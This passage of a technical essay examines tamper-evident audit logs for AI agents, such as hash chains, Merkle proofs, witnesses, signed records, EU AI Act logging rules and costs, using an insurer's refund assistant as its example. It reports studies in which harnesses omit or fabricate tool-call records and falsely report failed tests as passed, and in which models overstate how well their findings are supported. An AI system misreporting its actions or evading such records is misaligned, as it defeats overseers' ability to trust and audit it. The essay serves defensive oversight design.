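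- 19 and 17 give 76, which is Monday's root.
- 17 and 26 give 33, and then 19 and 33 give 88, which is Tuesday's root.

Both calculations use the same 19 and 17. With a secure hash function, Tuesday's log must therefore begin with Monday's six records. If the operator had deleted R5 in the meantime, he couldn't find hashes that satisfied both calculations. For a log of 1,048,576 records, this kind of proof needs at most 21 hashes.

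The proof exposes a deletion, a cut or a rewriting, but only if the auditor can rely on Monday's root. If she has to ask the insurer for it, an administrator who has rewritten the log can give her a false root that matches the rewritten log. Merkle trees have the same weakness as hash chains, although they make the outside copy much easier to use.

### Timestamps and public logs

One way to create an outside copy is to send the latest root to an independent timestamping service every hour. If the administrator rewrites Tuesday's records on Friday, the new roots will lack Tuesday's timestamps, and an auditor who expects hourly timestamps will notice. She will also notice if the administrator removes records, unless they were added after the last timestamp.

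However, timestamps do not prevent split views, because the service signs any hash it receives without comparing it with earlier ones. An insurer can keep two logs from the start, have the service timestamp both every hour, and show each reader the version that suits the insurer.

A transparency log publishes a signed statement of its size and root, called a checkpoint, and gives inclusion and consistency proofs to anyone who asks. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda gives the example of the Go Checksum Database, in which Google logs the name, version and hash of every software module version the database has observed. He notes that software using the older certificate logs accepts a signed promise that an entry will appear, whereas users of the newer logs check the inclusion proof itself. The insurer could adopt the stricter rule by having its payment service require an inclusion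 proof with each permit, so that a refund would have to be in the log before any money moved.

The company ArkForge uses both methods in the records it sells of agents' calls. According to ArkForge's *Evidence of what your AI agents sent and received*, each anchored record carries a timestamp and an index in Rekor, a public transparency log, and an auditor can check both even if ArkForge goes out of business. The timestamp and index are good evidence for a record the auditor already has. If the insurer has deleted its copy of a record, the entry in Rekor still exists, but she has to know to look for it.

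Someone also has to read the entries, because a faithfully kept log can contain 300 refunds to the same account without anyone noticing. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that people often believe they have verified a log after doing only some of the checks. Three of its four checks concern the log operator's conduct, and the fourth looks for evidence of wrongdoing in the entries.

### Witnesses

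Publishing checkpoints doesn't prevent split views unless readers compare what they received. Thousands of programmers use the Go database, but only a few auditors may ever see the insurer's log, and they may never talk to each other. A witness makes the comparison for them:

1. The log's operator signs a new checkpoint and sends it to the witness with a consistency proof from the last checkpoint that the witness accepted.
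2. The witness checks the proof. If it fails, the witness refuses to sign.
3. If the proof succeeds, the witness stores the new checkpoint in place of the old one and adds its own signature.
4. The auditor accepts only checkpoints that carry the witness's signature.

The witness doesn't need to see the records. It won't sign two conflicting histories, so the auditor and the regulator can't receive different versions of the log that both pass. It also won't sign a log that has been shortened or rewritten. An administrator could still present yesterday's checkpoint, which has a genuine signature, and omit every record added since. The auditor should therefore ask the witness for its latest checkpoint or require a recent one.

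The insurer could bribe a single witness or own it, so the auditor may want signatures from several. Suppose there are $n$ witnesses and each checkpoint needs $q$ signatures. Two conflicting checkpoints need $2q$ signatures in total, so at least

$$2q - n$$

witnesses must have signed both, which an honest witness never does. With five witnesses and four required signatures, three would have to cheat. The log can continue if one witness is offline, but not if two are. Requiring only three signatures lets the log survive two outages, but then one dishonest witness is enough to split the view.

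This calculation assumes that the witnesses fail separately. coproduct-opensource's *Split-Trust*, the documentation of an open-source project, lists events that could defeat a whole group at once, such as a leak of one cloud account's credentials or an unnoticed rollback of a machine's disk to an earlier snapshot. A witness restored from last week's snapshot has no record of this week's checkpoints and would sign a different continuation even when working correctly. Five witnesses in the insurer's own cloud account are little better than one. Because of such shared failures, the project recommends spreading witnesses across different providers and administrators.

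### Halo-record and Traefik's log

Kuan's halo-record uses a plain hash chain without signatures. The project's documentation calls this an advantage because anyone can check the chain without a secret key. The lack of a key also means that anyone who can edit the file can recompute the hashes. The documentation invites users to delete a line from a demonstration log and see that the check detects the deletion. It also warns that no such check can detect a record the operator never wrote.

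To detect a resealed chain, the project uses a witness that stores the number of records and the latest hash. These two values aren't enough to determine whether a new chain extends the old one, so an auditor with the file has to check that the chain had the stored hash at each stored length. Anyone can run a witness, but Help Net Security reports that one run by the operator proves nothing to a customer. Kuan plans to fund the project with a hosted witness service, so he has a commercial reason to stress the need for one, but the argument is sound.

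Traefik Labs, which makes gateway software, has built witnesses into its product. Its *What's new in Traefik Hub?* (2026) lists the feature as generally available from 30 September. The gateway puts fingerprints of its log entries into a Merkle tree, and witnesses that the customer chooses sign the checkpoints. According to Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance*, a customer can put a witness under the control of its risk team or an outside auditor. The log entries stay in the customer's storage. An outside auditor would be better for the insurer, since the risk team answers to the same management as the people it watches.

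Traefik Labs makes stronger claims for the feature in some places than in others. The release notes recommend it for proving that logs are "complete and unaltered", and the company's *MCP Gateway* advertises evidence of "every allow and deny". The launch announcement claims only that outsiders can verify that "previously witnessed history has not been rewritten or shortened", which is all a witness can establish. The announcement also leaves transaction correctness to the system behind the gateway, and business outcomes to the application's own records.

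Records are also exposed for a short period before they are witnessed. Since a release on 15 October, the gateway's minimum checkpoint interval has been 100 milliseconds for local files, 1 second for Amazon's cloud and 1.2 seconds for Google's. At twelve model invocations a second, about twelve records could be waiting for the next checkpoint on Amazon's cloud, even at the shortest interval. The same release fixed a fault that had let some requests skip a usage plan's limits when the gateway couldn't identify the application. Witnesses can't prevent a fault like that, because they check only that the log has grown correctly.

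### The IETF's architecture

In June 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops Internet standards, published a general design for such logs, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026). To make a signed statement transparent, its issuer sends it to a separate service, which registers it in a log and returns a "receipt". Here, "receipt" means evidence of registration, not the signed record itself. The architecture is on the standards track, so it has a much firmer status than the individual drafts of record formats. It doesn't define how a program should communicate with the service, but *SCRAPI* (2026), a working-group draft, proposes a web interface for that.

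The architecture was written for supply chains, and several individual drafts adapt it or its methods to AI agents. They differ on who runs the log. In *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), the agent's operator signs the records and an independent "Evidence Custodian" runs the service. In *AGTP-LOG* (2026), each platform has its own log by default, and logs can act as witnesses for each other. The insurer could more easily rewrite a log on its own platform than one at a custodian, so AGTP-LOG depends more on its witnesses. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a format for records of whole conversations, including tool calls, which an operator can register with such a service.

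These proposals overlap considerably. *Agent Action Receipts* (2026), itself an individual draft, compares its design with seven others, including those of Farley, Gomes Marques and Emirdag. An auditor may therefore have to check several formats to compare two companies' logs.

### Records that never entered the log

These defences protect only what entered the log. *Hearsay* found that SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, omitted some tool calls from its records. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent three in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or one other reason, tool calls were missing from its records in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. A Merkle tree over those records would still have passed every check. The researchers noticed the gaps only because a program outside the harness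 kept a separate record.

The log's completeness therefore depends on the premises of non-bypassability, but the insurer also needs a complete log to test those premises. If someone could have deleted an approval, a payment with no recorded approval might indicate either a bypass or a deletion. A witnessed log lets the insurer rule out that someone deleted an approval that a checkpoint covers. The insurer can then look for a forgotten script, or for an approval that the layer failed to record.

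Regular signed counts make the log more useful for this comparison. At the end of every hour, the layer signs a statement with the number of decisions it made, even if that number is zero, the first and last record numbers, and the current root. It sends this statement to the witnesses. Otherwise, an hour with no records might mean either that no customer asked for a refund or that someone had switched off the recorder. Because a quiet hour still produces a signed zero, a missing statement needs an explanation. If the payment service paid refunds during an hour with no statement, the insurer can start by investigating that hour.

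But the layer can count only the requests that reach it. If a forgotten script pays one refund on top of the day's 4,000, the 24 counts still add up to 4,000. An engineer might also have started a second copy of the layer for a test, with its own key and log. Its counts may be correct, but the auditor won't ask for them unless she knows that the copy exists. An operator could also alter the layer so that it doesn't count certain refunds, and the witnesses would still sign every checkpoint. In each case, the auditor needs a count from someone else, such as the payment service's total of 4,001, to find the missing refund.

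## What a signed record proves and what it does not

Suppose the insurer's log passes every test for missing records, and the signature on REC-90417 is valid. The auditor would like to conclude that on 5 October the insurer checked a refund against its rules and paid a customer 180 euros. The signature shows only that someone used the layer's key to sign those exact bytes. To get from the signature to the refund, she needs five premises:

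1. Nobody except the layer could use its key.
2. The layer observed what it recorded.
3. It recorded this truthfully.
4. Nothing missing from the record or the log would change her conclusion.
5. The record covers the payment as well as the decision to allow it.

### Testing the premises on the refund

A thief who copied the key could have signed REC-90417. An independent timestamp exposes a backdated forgery, but not one made between the theft and its discovery. *Notarized Agents* proposes a protocol, Sello, in which a verifier rejects every record that a public log received on or after the key's revocation date. If the theft happened on 1 October and the insurer revoked the key on 10 October, a record forged on 5 October still passes. If the insurer dates the revocation back to 1 October, its genuine records from those nine days fail too. The auditor would then need other evidence of the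 refund, such as the payment service's records.

The layer received the amount and the account directly, but it got the model's name and the hash of the prompt from the harness. For those two fields, its signature is evidence only of what the harness reported. Some designs don't clearly distinguish what the signer observed from what was reported to it. Gupta (2025) claims in *Verifiability-First Agents* that signed receipts record "proof of what was actually executed". In that design, a wrapper around each tool call hashes the arguments and the result, and a local service signs the hashes it receives. Because the service doesn't observe the tool, a faulty wrapper could request 1,800 euros, report 180, and still get a valid receipt. In Gupta's 150 test episodes, the receipts allowed a perfect reconstruction of the agent's actions only 85% of the time. The evaluation is also inconsistent, since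 the text puts false alarms below 7% and the results table puts them at 9%.

Even a layer that observed the refund could record it falsely, because of a programming error or because its owner wanted it to. Other papers state this limit more openly. *CATP* (2026) describes an authorisation system that must store each decision before it releases the action, but says that the signed receipt "cannot independently prove the host's execution order or honesty". The receipts in *Actions with Receipts* (2026) tie each claim in an agent's answer to a source passage and to the run that produced it, but the security argument assumes that the logger and the program running the tools are trustworthy during the run.

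A record can also be true in every field and still mislead. If a call-centre employee had refunded the same premium by hand an hour earlier, REC-90417 would still correctly describe an approved refund of 180 euros. An auditor who read only that record would wrongly conclude that the customer got her money back only once. Which omissions matter depends on the auditor's question, so no record format can rule out every misleading omission.

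The last premise fails if the record covers only the decision. Errico therefore requires every receipt to contain the result of the action and details of any error. A layer that stores its record before making a payment has to add the result in a second record. The result comes from the payment service's reply, so if the service accepts the transfer and the bank returns the money two days later because the account has closed, the signed outcome is still "success".

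### What an outsider can check

Of the five premises, truthfulness and completeness depend most on the conduct of whoever writes the record. *Hearsay* provides the best evidence on whether an outsider can check these two premises. The study is named after the courtroom rule that a party's account of its own conduct doesn't prove what happened.

None of the sixteen agent frameworks in the study's audit, which all appear to be coding tools, kept a record that an outsider could check. Thirteen had nothing like one, and three had just an append-only log that the framework itself wrote. A language model made these judgements and had to quote a file and line for each one. A model from another vendor also found no framework that kept such a record. Human reviewers checked other parts of the audit, but not these judgements.

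A hash chain doesn't make up for this. The researchers added one to aider, and it passed verification on all 28 deliberately false records, half of which contained an invented claim that every test had passed.

The next experiment asked whether a careful reader could do better. Five coding harnesses each attempted fourteen programming tasks twice, and models from three vendors read the resulting records. The readers correctly named the fault that the agent had worked on in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with at most 17% when they had only the final code. The records were therefore useful. But when the researchers removed, changed or added one entry in copies of 115 records, the readers often failed to notice:

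| Reader | Altered records it called altered | Unaltered records it called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

Claude Sonnet 5 was the best at telling altered records from genuine ones, and it noticed about half of the alterations. Gemini caught more, but only because it also suspected so many genuine records. Omissions were especially hard to detect. When asked directly whether a record was faithful, DeepSeek doubted 8 of 14 records with a missing reply and 11 of 14 genuine ones.

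The models also overrated their evidence. When required to state which of their quotations rested on something other than the agent's own words, they claimed shares 18 to 55 percentage points higher than a mechanical count supported. An auditor who asks a model to review the insurer's logs should therefore not rely on the model's account of how well its findings are supported.

### A second writer

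The researchers then kept a ledger outside the harness, at the two boundaries it has to cross, one with the model and one with the environment. A proxy logged every request to the model and every reply, and another program logged every process that started and every file that changed in the environment. A script compared this ledger with the harness's record in both directions, so the comparison didn't depend on a reader's judgement. An entry found only in the ledger meant that the harness had omitted something, and an entry found only in the record meant that the harness had fabricated or changed something.

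In the most convincing test, the researchers finalized all the comparison rules before 84 new runs with a model from a third vendor. The script detected 64 of 66 alterations, including all 19 invented entries. It raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records, though it reported real omissions by SWE-agent in 15 of them. The rules flagged every record when the researchers compared it with the ledger of a different run, so the absence of false alarms wasn't simply due to lenient rules.

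In an earlier test, the script caught 109 of 115 altered records, but its false-alarm rate in that test is less reliable because the researchers added some exemptions after reading the records. The script needs these exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself. With only the exemptions named in advance, it flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records.

A harness can also give the model false information. In another 14 runs, the researchers made a harness report failed tests as passed, both to the model and in its own record. The ledger at the model boundary therefore contained the same false results. The ledger at the environment boundary, however, contained the exit code, the number a program returns to indicate success or failure. That ledger exposed the false report in all 11 runs that had a failed result to change, and raised no alarm in 14 comparison runs. The insurer could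 face the same problem if the harness changed "declined" to "paid" in the payment service's reply. The model, relying on that reply, would tell the customer that her money was on its way, and only a record made at the payment service's end would show that the payment had been declined.

The researchers also gave a model the comparison rules and asked it to defeat them. It found one weakness, which they repaired, and none of its attempts in a second round succeeded.

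An operator who controls the ledger could still rewrite it, so the researchers compared it with the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs. Every copy matched byte for byte. This shows that an outside copy can be available, but it doesn't test a dishonest operator, because the study assumed an honest one. The copies also cover only traffic with the model. When the researchers later added two harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 72% of the calls from one and 74% from the other.

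The tasks were all programming tasks lasting at most seven minutes, and the researchers made the alterations themselves. The percentages may therefore be quite different for an assistant that deals with customers all day. I expect the main result to carry over, because a harness's log can't be checked by comparison unless there is something else to compare it with.

### The layer as the second writer

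An execution-control layer is already at one of these boundaries. If the harness can't write to the layer's log, the insurer can compare the two logs just as the researchers did. A refund that appears only in the harness's log may be fabricated or may have bypassed the layer, while one that appears only in the layer's log is one the harness failed to record.

A signed record can be used to check only what passes through the layer. A layer in front of the payment service does not record a message in which the assistant promises a customer 500 euros. To check that promise, the insurer needs the log of a gateway between the harness and the model. In the 84 runs, the researchers blocked every network route out of the harness except the logging proxy, so their ledger also depended on the harness being unable to bypass the proxy.

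It also works only if the layer's owner has no reason to lie. If the insurer suspects a fault in its own harness or an attack on its assistant, the layer's records are good evidence because the insurer gains nothing by deceiving itself. But if a regulator suspects the insurer of refusing refunds it owed, those records are the insurer's account of its own conduct. Attested hardware would help by showing which code wrote the records, but the insurer chose that code. The payment service can't check the records either, because it has no record of refunds the insurer never requested.

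### Claims about every refund

Companies usually make claims about many actions, such as "an employee approves every refund above 300 euros". *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* lists what a company must specify before anyone can check such a claim: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The insurer might promise that for every refund above 300 euros paid in October at the assistant's request, an employee had already approved the exact amount and account under version 12 of the policy. The auditor would check this against the payment service's list and a separate log of approvals.

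An auditor can find a claim supported, contradicted or undecidable. In the paper's invented example, a firm claims that a person approves every external e-mail its agent sends. For one e-mail, the agent's chat interface recorded a confirmation, but the server that issues approvals held none for that recipient and attachment. Since the server's log was complete, this one e-mail contradicts the claim. For another e-mail, the firm had lost the server's log for that hour. The auditor can't tell whether an approval existed, so the claim is undecidable for that e-mail, and it would be a mistake to call it a violation.

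One unapproved refund is enough to contradict the claim that every refund had an approval, but supporting the claim requires evidence about every refund. The paper proves that the insurer's own records can't provide this. The records for October could be identical whether every refund had an approval or the insurer also paid an unapproved refund and left it out. A rule that reads only these records must give the same verdict in both cases, so "supported" would be wrong in the second. To support the claim, the auditor needs records that would have been different if the insurer had paid the extra refund, such as the payment service's list.

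The proof assumes that outside writers are accurate and that the insurer may omit actions but never invents them. Even a properly recorded approval doesn't show what the employee understood when she gave it.

### Who should sign

The candidates observe different parts of the refund:

| Signer | What it observes | What it can't vouch for |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer's layer | The proposed refund and the decision, including refusals | The insurer's honesty |
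| The model provider | The prompt and the model's reply | What the harness did with the reply |
| The payment service | The request and the payment | Refunds the layer refused |

*Notarized Agents* argues that the receiving service should sign the record, comparing it to a notary who is present at an event but independent of the parties. In Sello, the service signs a statement containing hashes of the request and the result, encrypts it for the agent's owner, and publishes it in a public log. Someone who takes over the agent, or the computers it runs on, can't forge the service's signature. But here the insurer owns the agent, so a regulator would need the insurer's help to decrypt the statements.

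The service may also have reasons to lie, for example to hide that it paid twice, and it could collude with the insurer. The log might return ten statements when twenty match the request, and all ten would verify. An agent that doesn't call a participating service leaves no statement. The larger obstacle is that no service had adopted Sello in 2026, and the paper acknowledges that services have little incentive to do so. The paper also overstates how unusual the idea is. Its comparison says that a rival system called Signet lacks receiver-side signing, but the paper also describes Signet's tool server as signing responses with the server's own key.

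A receiving service is independent only if someone other than the insurer runs it. If the insurer uses its own program to check permits before requests reach the payment provider, that program's signature adds little evidence in a dispute with the insurer.

When a dispute concerns what the model proposed, the model provider's stored copies are useful evidence. They don't need signatures if the auditor gets them directly from the provider. But the provider may not keep them long enough. *Hearsay* retrieved its copies within 24 hours, while an insurance dispute can begin years after the refund.

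For refunds, I think the layer should sign the decision and the payment service should sign the payment, both using the number RF-208. The insurer would then need the payment service's help to invent or hide a payment. Signatures from the insurer's other programs would achieve much less, because the insurer would control all the keys. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* similarly recommends that standards name a second writer for every class of consequential action, and that operators routinely compare the two sets of records.

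No payment service receives refusals, so someone else must hold the second copy. The insurer could give the customer a signed copy of each refusal at the time, which would give her evidence that the insurer couldn't later delete.

### What EU law requires

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk AI system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after the system is on the market. For remote biometric identification systems only, the article lists minimum log contents, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results. It doesn't mention signatures, hash chains or independent writers.

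The duty doesn't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. Article 12 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

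Articles 19 and 26 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, require providers and deployers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 19 covers the provider, which here means the company that develops the AI system or markets it under its own name. Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Neither article requires signatures. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes made since, and an operator should rely on the amended wording. An insurer that deleted its logs after six months would have none to show an auditor two years later, even if it had signed them.

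These duties may not cover the claims assistant. Annex III includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but an assistant that only refunds duplicate premiums does neither. That would change if the insurer also used it to set premiums.

A harmonised European standard could fill in the technical detail. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers, but it may comply in other ways. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, the European logging standard, prEN 18229-1, was still awaiting approval in late September 2026, and the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 was a final draft. Because neither standard was finished, neither could make signatures the expected way to comply.

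The explicit requirements for protected logs are in Internet-Drafts, which have no legal force. The same paper describes a working-group draft on agent identity that requires tamper-evident audit records, but its minimum fields include the requested action without details such as the recipient. Gomes Marques links the fields of his signed records to Articles 12 and 26, but his draft, not the Act, requires the signatures and timestamps. An operator could therefore satisfy Article 12 with unsigned logs. It could also sign every entry and still breach the article if the logs left out events needed to identify a risk. According to the July version of his draft, the hash chain can establish only whether the same bytes passed through a particular agent at a particular time.

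## Costs in latency, availability, storage and privacy

To have evidence of everything its claims assistant does, the insurer has to record model invocations as well as refunds. Suppose the layer writes three records for each invocation: one before the prompt goes to the model, one after the layer checks the reply, and one of what followed, such as the text the customer received or the result of a tool call. At 1,000,000 invocations a day, that makes 3,000,000 records, or about 35 a second on average.

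### Latency

Cryptography causes very little of the delay. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) reports that creating a signature took about 0.10 milliseconds and verifying one about 0.09 on an ordinary eight-core computer. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), all the checks for a request with one tool call took about 0.17 milliseconds on a laptop, although the researchers didn't test heavy loads.

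Waiting for the disk to confirm a signed record takes much longer than checking the policy or creating the record. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, timed each step on one computer with four workers (parallel streams of requests). The median policy check took 0.001 milliseconds. Adding a signed record that might still be only in memory raised the median to 0.14 milliseconds, and waiting for the disk to confirm the record raised it to 16. Much of that time is queueing, because only one worker can write at a time. With a single worker, the median including disk confirmation was about 4 milliseconds.

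The software in *Authenticated Workflows* skips this wait by writing its audit log in the background, so its timings leave out the slowest step. In Beshane's system, each receipt shows whether the disk had confirmed the record. Beshane's measurements cover one computer and one simple policy, but they are more careful than most. Beshane also admits that the released prototype of an earlier version did not reproduce the performance an earlier paper claimed for it.

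For comparison, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol* gives the time until that model's first answer token as 1.89 seconds without reasoning and 45.97 seconds at the highest reasoning setting. Epoch AI estimates 2.34 seconds for the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, with reasoning off and a prompt of about 50,000 tokens. A rough budget for an invocation that leads to a refund is:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Firewall check, as in *AEGIS* | 8.3 ms |
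| Evidence check, permit and simulated action, as in Zheng and Yang's prototype | 7.2 ms |
| Three records confirmed on disk, at 4 ms each | 12 ms |
| Total added by the layer | 27.5 ms |
| First answer token, GPT-5.6 Sol without reasoning | 1,890 ms |
| First answer token, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting | 45,970 ms |

The layer adds about 1.5% to the shorter wait and 0.06% to the longer one. These percentages are based on adding up measurements from different machines, and they leave out most network delays. *Connection Escrow* (2026) describes a system that holds an agent's outgoing connection until a separate program approves it. The median hold was 4.3 milliseconds, including 0.024 milliseconds for the policy decision. With 16 agents sharing two processors, the hold rose to 32 milliseconds. The layer's share of the wait will also grow as models get faster.

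Some designs are much slower. A second language model that judges each action takes 150 to 500 milliseconds, according to *Authenticated Workflows*. *aiAuthZ* measured 53 milliseconds for a remote registry lookup and at most 0.03 milliseconds for a local decision. *CATP* takes 184 milliseconds to issue a receipt because it first rechecks its whole audit chain. At that rate, processing each day's 3,000,000 records would take 153 hours.

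Human approval takes longest, but the operator can sometimes get it in advance. *ZeroGate* (2026) gives the example of a team that finishes a report before its release time. The team can have the exact file and destination approved early, leaving only a quick check at release. The insurer could do this for scheduled claim payments, but not for a refund a customer has just requested.

The insurer also has to plan for busy periods. Beshane's prototype confirmed about 243 records a second, seven times the insurer's average, however many workers it had. If the busiest minutes bring ten times the average, requests will queue. The usual remedy is to confirm several waiting records with one disk operation. Dropping records would be worse than queueing. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Hoang and Shoaib, 2025) reports that existing tamper-evident loggers lose a lot of data under heavy load.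 The paper's logger, Nitro, performed 10 to 25 times better under stress with almost no loss.

### Checking a streamed reply

Most chat services stream replies, showing the text as the model generates it. The layer can buffer the text and check it before release, or release it immediately and check it afterwards.

AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two filtering modes. By default, the filter scans each piece of a reply before releasing it. In asynchronous mode, it releases each piece immediately and blocks later pieces once it finds a problem. By then the customer may have read sensitive information, such as another customer's diagnosis, and AWS does not support masking such information in this mode. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails holds back the entire reply by default, and checks it in pieces if the operator turns on streaming.

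*SentGuard* (2026) gives formulas for the cost of buffering. Let a reply have $N$ tokens in $M$ sentences, let the model generate $v$ tokens a second, and let each check take $D$ seconds. If the layer checks the whole reply once, the reply is complete after $N/v + D$. If the model pauses while the layer checks each sentence, it takes $N/v + MD$. If the model continues during the checks, it takes

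$$\frac{N}{v} + (M-1)\max\left(0,\; D - \frac{N/M}{v}\right) + D.$$

The middle term is zero if the layer can check one sentence before the model finishes the next. In *SentGuard*'s tests, an average reply had 160 tokens in 16 sentences, and a check took 36 milliseconds. The table applies these figures to speeds of 50 and 750 tokens a second. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced the faster speed as up to 14 times OpenAI's standard speed. Each cell gives the seconds from the start of generation until the customer has the first sentence and until they have the whole reply.

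| Method | 50 tokens a second | 750 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| Release unchecked | 0.20, then 3.20 | 0.01, then 0.21 |
| Check each sentence while the model continues | 0.24, then 3.24 | 0.05, then 0.59 |
| Check each sentence while the model pauses | 0.24, then 3.78 | 0.05, then 0.79 |
| Check the whole reply at the end | 3.24 for both | 0.25 for both |

At ordinary speed, checking each sentence while the model continues writing delays that sentence by only 0.04 seconds, so releasing unchecked text saves very little time. At 750 tokens a second, the checks fall behind, but the insurer can hold the whole reply for a quarter of a second. This assumes that checking a whole reply takes no longer than checking one sentence, which may be optimistic.

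A filter that checks every token has more trouble keeping up with the model. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) divides the filter's time per decision by the model's time per token. If the ratio is above 1, the customer receives text at the filter's speed rather than the model's. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that one filter takes 0.37 milliseconds per token when it serves 64 replies at once, but this figure is the filter's total time divided by the number of replies. Each decision still takes 23.7 milliseconds, so a customer would see at most about 42 tokens a second, however fast the model is. The researchers expect further optimisation to reduce the delay for a single reply substantially.

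Checking a reply in larger pieces requires fewer checks. Kong's gateway documentation, *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, gives the example of a 50-token buffer. With that buffer, a 160-token reply needs 4 checks instead of the 16 needed to check each sentence separately. The insurer would run 4,000,000 checks a day instead of 16,000,000.

The layer can treat tool calls more strictly than text by holding each call until it is complete. This adds almost no delay, because the harness can't use a partial call, such as half a refund request. If the layer stops a reply partway, the outcome record should contain the hash of the text the layer released, which may be shorter than the text the model generated.

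### Availability

A layer that is up 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it fails closed, the service stops for those 43 minutes, and about 30,000 of the month's 30 million invocations fail.

The layer's downtime adds to that of other systems. Suppose the layer, the model provider and the payment service are each up 99.9% of the time and fail independently. Refunds would then be unavailable for about 86 minutes a month without the layer and 130 with it.

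Fatmi's design lets the layer either defer or deny an action when it can't reach a decision. During an outage, the harness could queue refund requests and submit them when the layer is running again. Most customers would hardly notice a refund that arrives 43 minutes late, but a customer waiting for an answer in a chat would notice that delay.

Running additional copies of the layer, called replicas, reduces the downtime. If two copies fail independently and either can do the work alone, both are down for 2.6 seconds a month. But real copies share causes of failure, such as a faulty policy file or an expired certificate. If a tenth of the original downtime has a shared cause, the service stops for more than four minutes a month.

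Replicas also make it harder to keep the records in order. Beshane's prototype avoids the problem by letting only one program write to the log at a time. A standby can take over, but it must first check the existing records, which took about one second for 100,000 records. A full day's log would take about half a minute if the time keeps growing in proportion. The standby also needs a copy of every record up to the crash, so the first machine must send it each record before the refund goes ahead.

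Alternatively, each replica can keep its own log. This is faster, but the auditor needs a list of all the replicas and can't always tell which of two decisions came first. Separate logs can also lead to wrong decisions. If the policy allows three refunds a month and a customer sends her third and fourth requests at the same moment to different replicas, each replica may count two earlier refunds and approve the request it received. The replicas therefore need a shared count, and the system that keeps it can fail too.

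Three replicas can keep records in a single order if at least two must agree on every record. If the replicas fail independently, fewer than two are available for about 8 seconds a month. However, every record has to wait for a round trip to another machine.

The replicas also need signing keys. If they all hold the same key, a thief can steal it from any of them. Separate keys limit the damage from a stolen key to one replica's records, but auditors then have to keep track of every key. Keeping one key in a shared hardware device makes that device a new single point of failure. Errico suggests distributing the policy decision, so that a compromised machine can't approve an action alone.

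When Asqav, the signing service from Gomes Marques's company, is unreachable, the customer's software can sign actions locally and upload the records later, according to Help Net Security. This lets the assistant keep working, but until the upload, only the insurer holds the records, and it could leave some out.

### Storage

An Ed25519 signature takes 64 bytes, so signing 3,000,000 records a day produces 192 MB of signatures daily, or 70 GB a year. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge these signatures, which matters for records that an auditor may read many years from now. ML-DSA is a standardised scheme designed to resist such attacks. ML-DSA-65, the middle of its three versions, has signatures of 3,309 bytes (*Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* (2026) lists the sizes for all three). Signing every record with it would produce 9.9 GB of signatures a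 day, or 3.6 TB a year.

Signing records with ML-DSA-65, a post-quantum scheme, takes little computing time. *Post-Quantum Authentication of IoT Data on Ethereum* (2026) measured 0.09 milliseconds per signature on a desktop processor, so one core would need less than five minutes to produce a day's signatures. Another post-quantum scheme, SLH-DSA-128s, took 476 milliseconds per signature and would need about 17 cores working all day.

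Signatures account for only part of the storage. A receipt in *CATP* takes 977 bytes including its Ed25519 signature, and one in *Notarized Agents* takes 467. At 977 bytes each, the insurer's records come to 2.9 GB a day, or 12.7 GB with ML-DSA-65 signatures instead. Zheng and Yang's proof for an action that passes through three components takes 12.4 KiB, but the insurer needs one only for each refund, so 4,000 refunds a day add about 51 MB. Keeping the conversations could easily take more space than all of this, adding 20 GB a day if a prompt and its reply average 20 kB.

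### One signature for 1,000 records

The layer can reduce the cost of large signatures by putting records into a Merkle tree and signing only the root. *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (2025) gives the general formula. For $N$ records in batches of $b$, with signatures of $s$ bytes, the signatures take

$$\lceil N/b \rceil \cdot s \text{ bytes.}$$

With 1,000 records in a batch, the insurer needs 3,000 ML-DSA-65 signatures a day, which take up 9.9 MB. Each record also needs an inclusion proof of up to 10 hashes, or 320 bytes, because a tree with 10 levels has room for 1,024 records. Storing all the proofs takes up to 960 MB a day, which brings the total to about a tenth of the 9.9 GB needed to sign each record separately. If the insurer keeps the records, it can recompute the proofs on request and needs only 9.9 MB a day of extra storage.

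Batching increases storage with Ed25519, because each stored proof is five times as large as the signature it replaces. With ML-DSA, a customer who receives a single record needs both the proof and the root's signature, which together take 3,629 bytes, more than a separate signature for that record would. A reader who already has the roots doesn't need the root's signature. *Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI for Kubernetes and Cloud-Native 5G/B5G Core* (2026) describes certificates that work this way and carry no signature.

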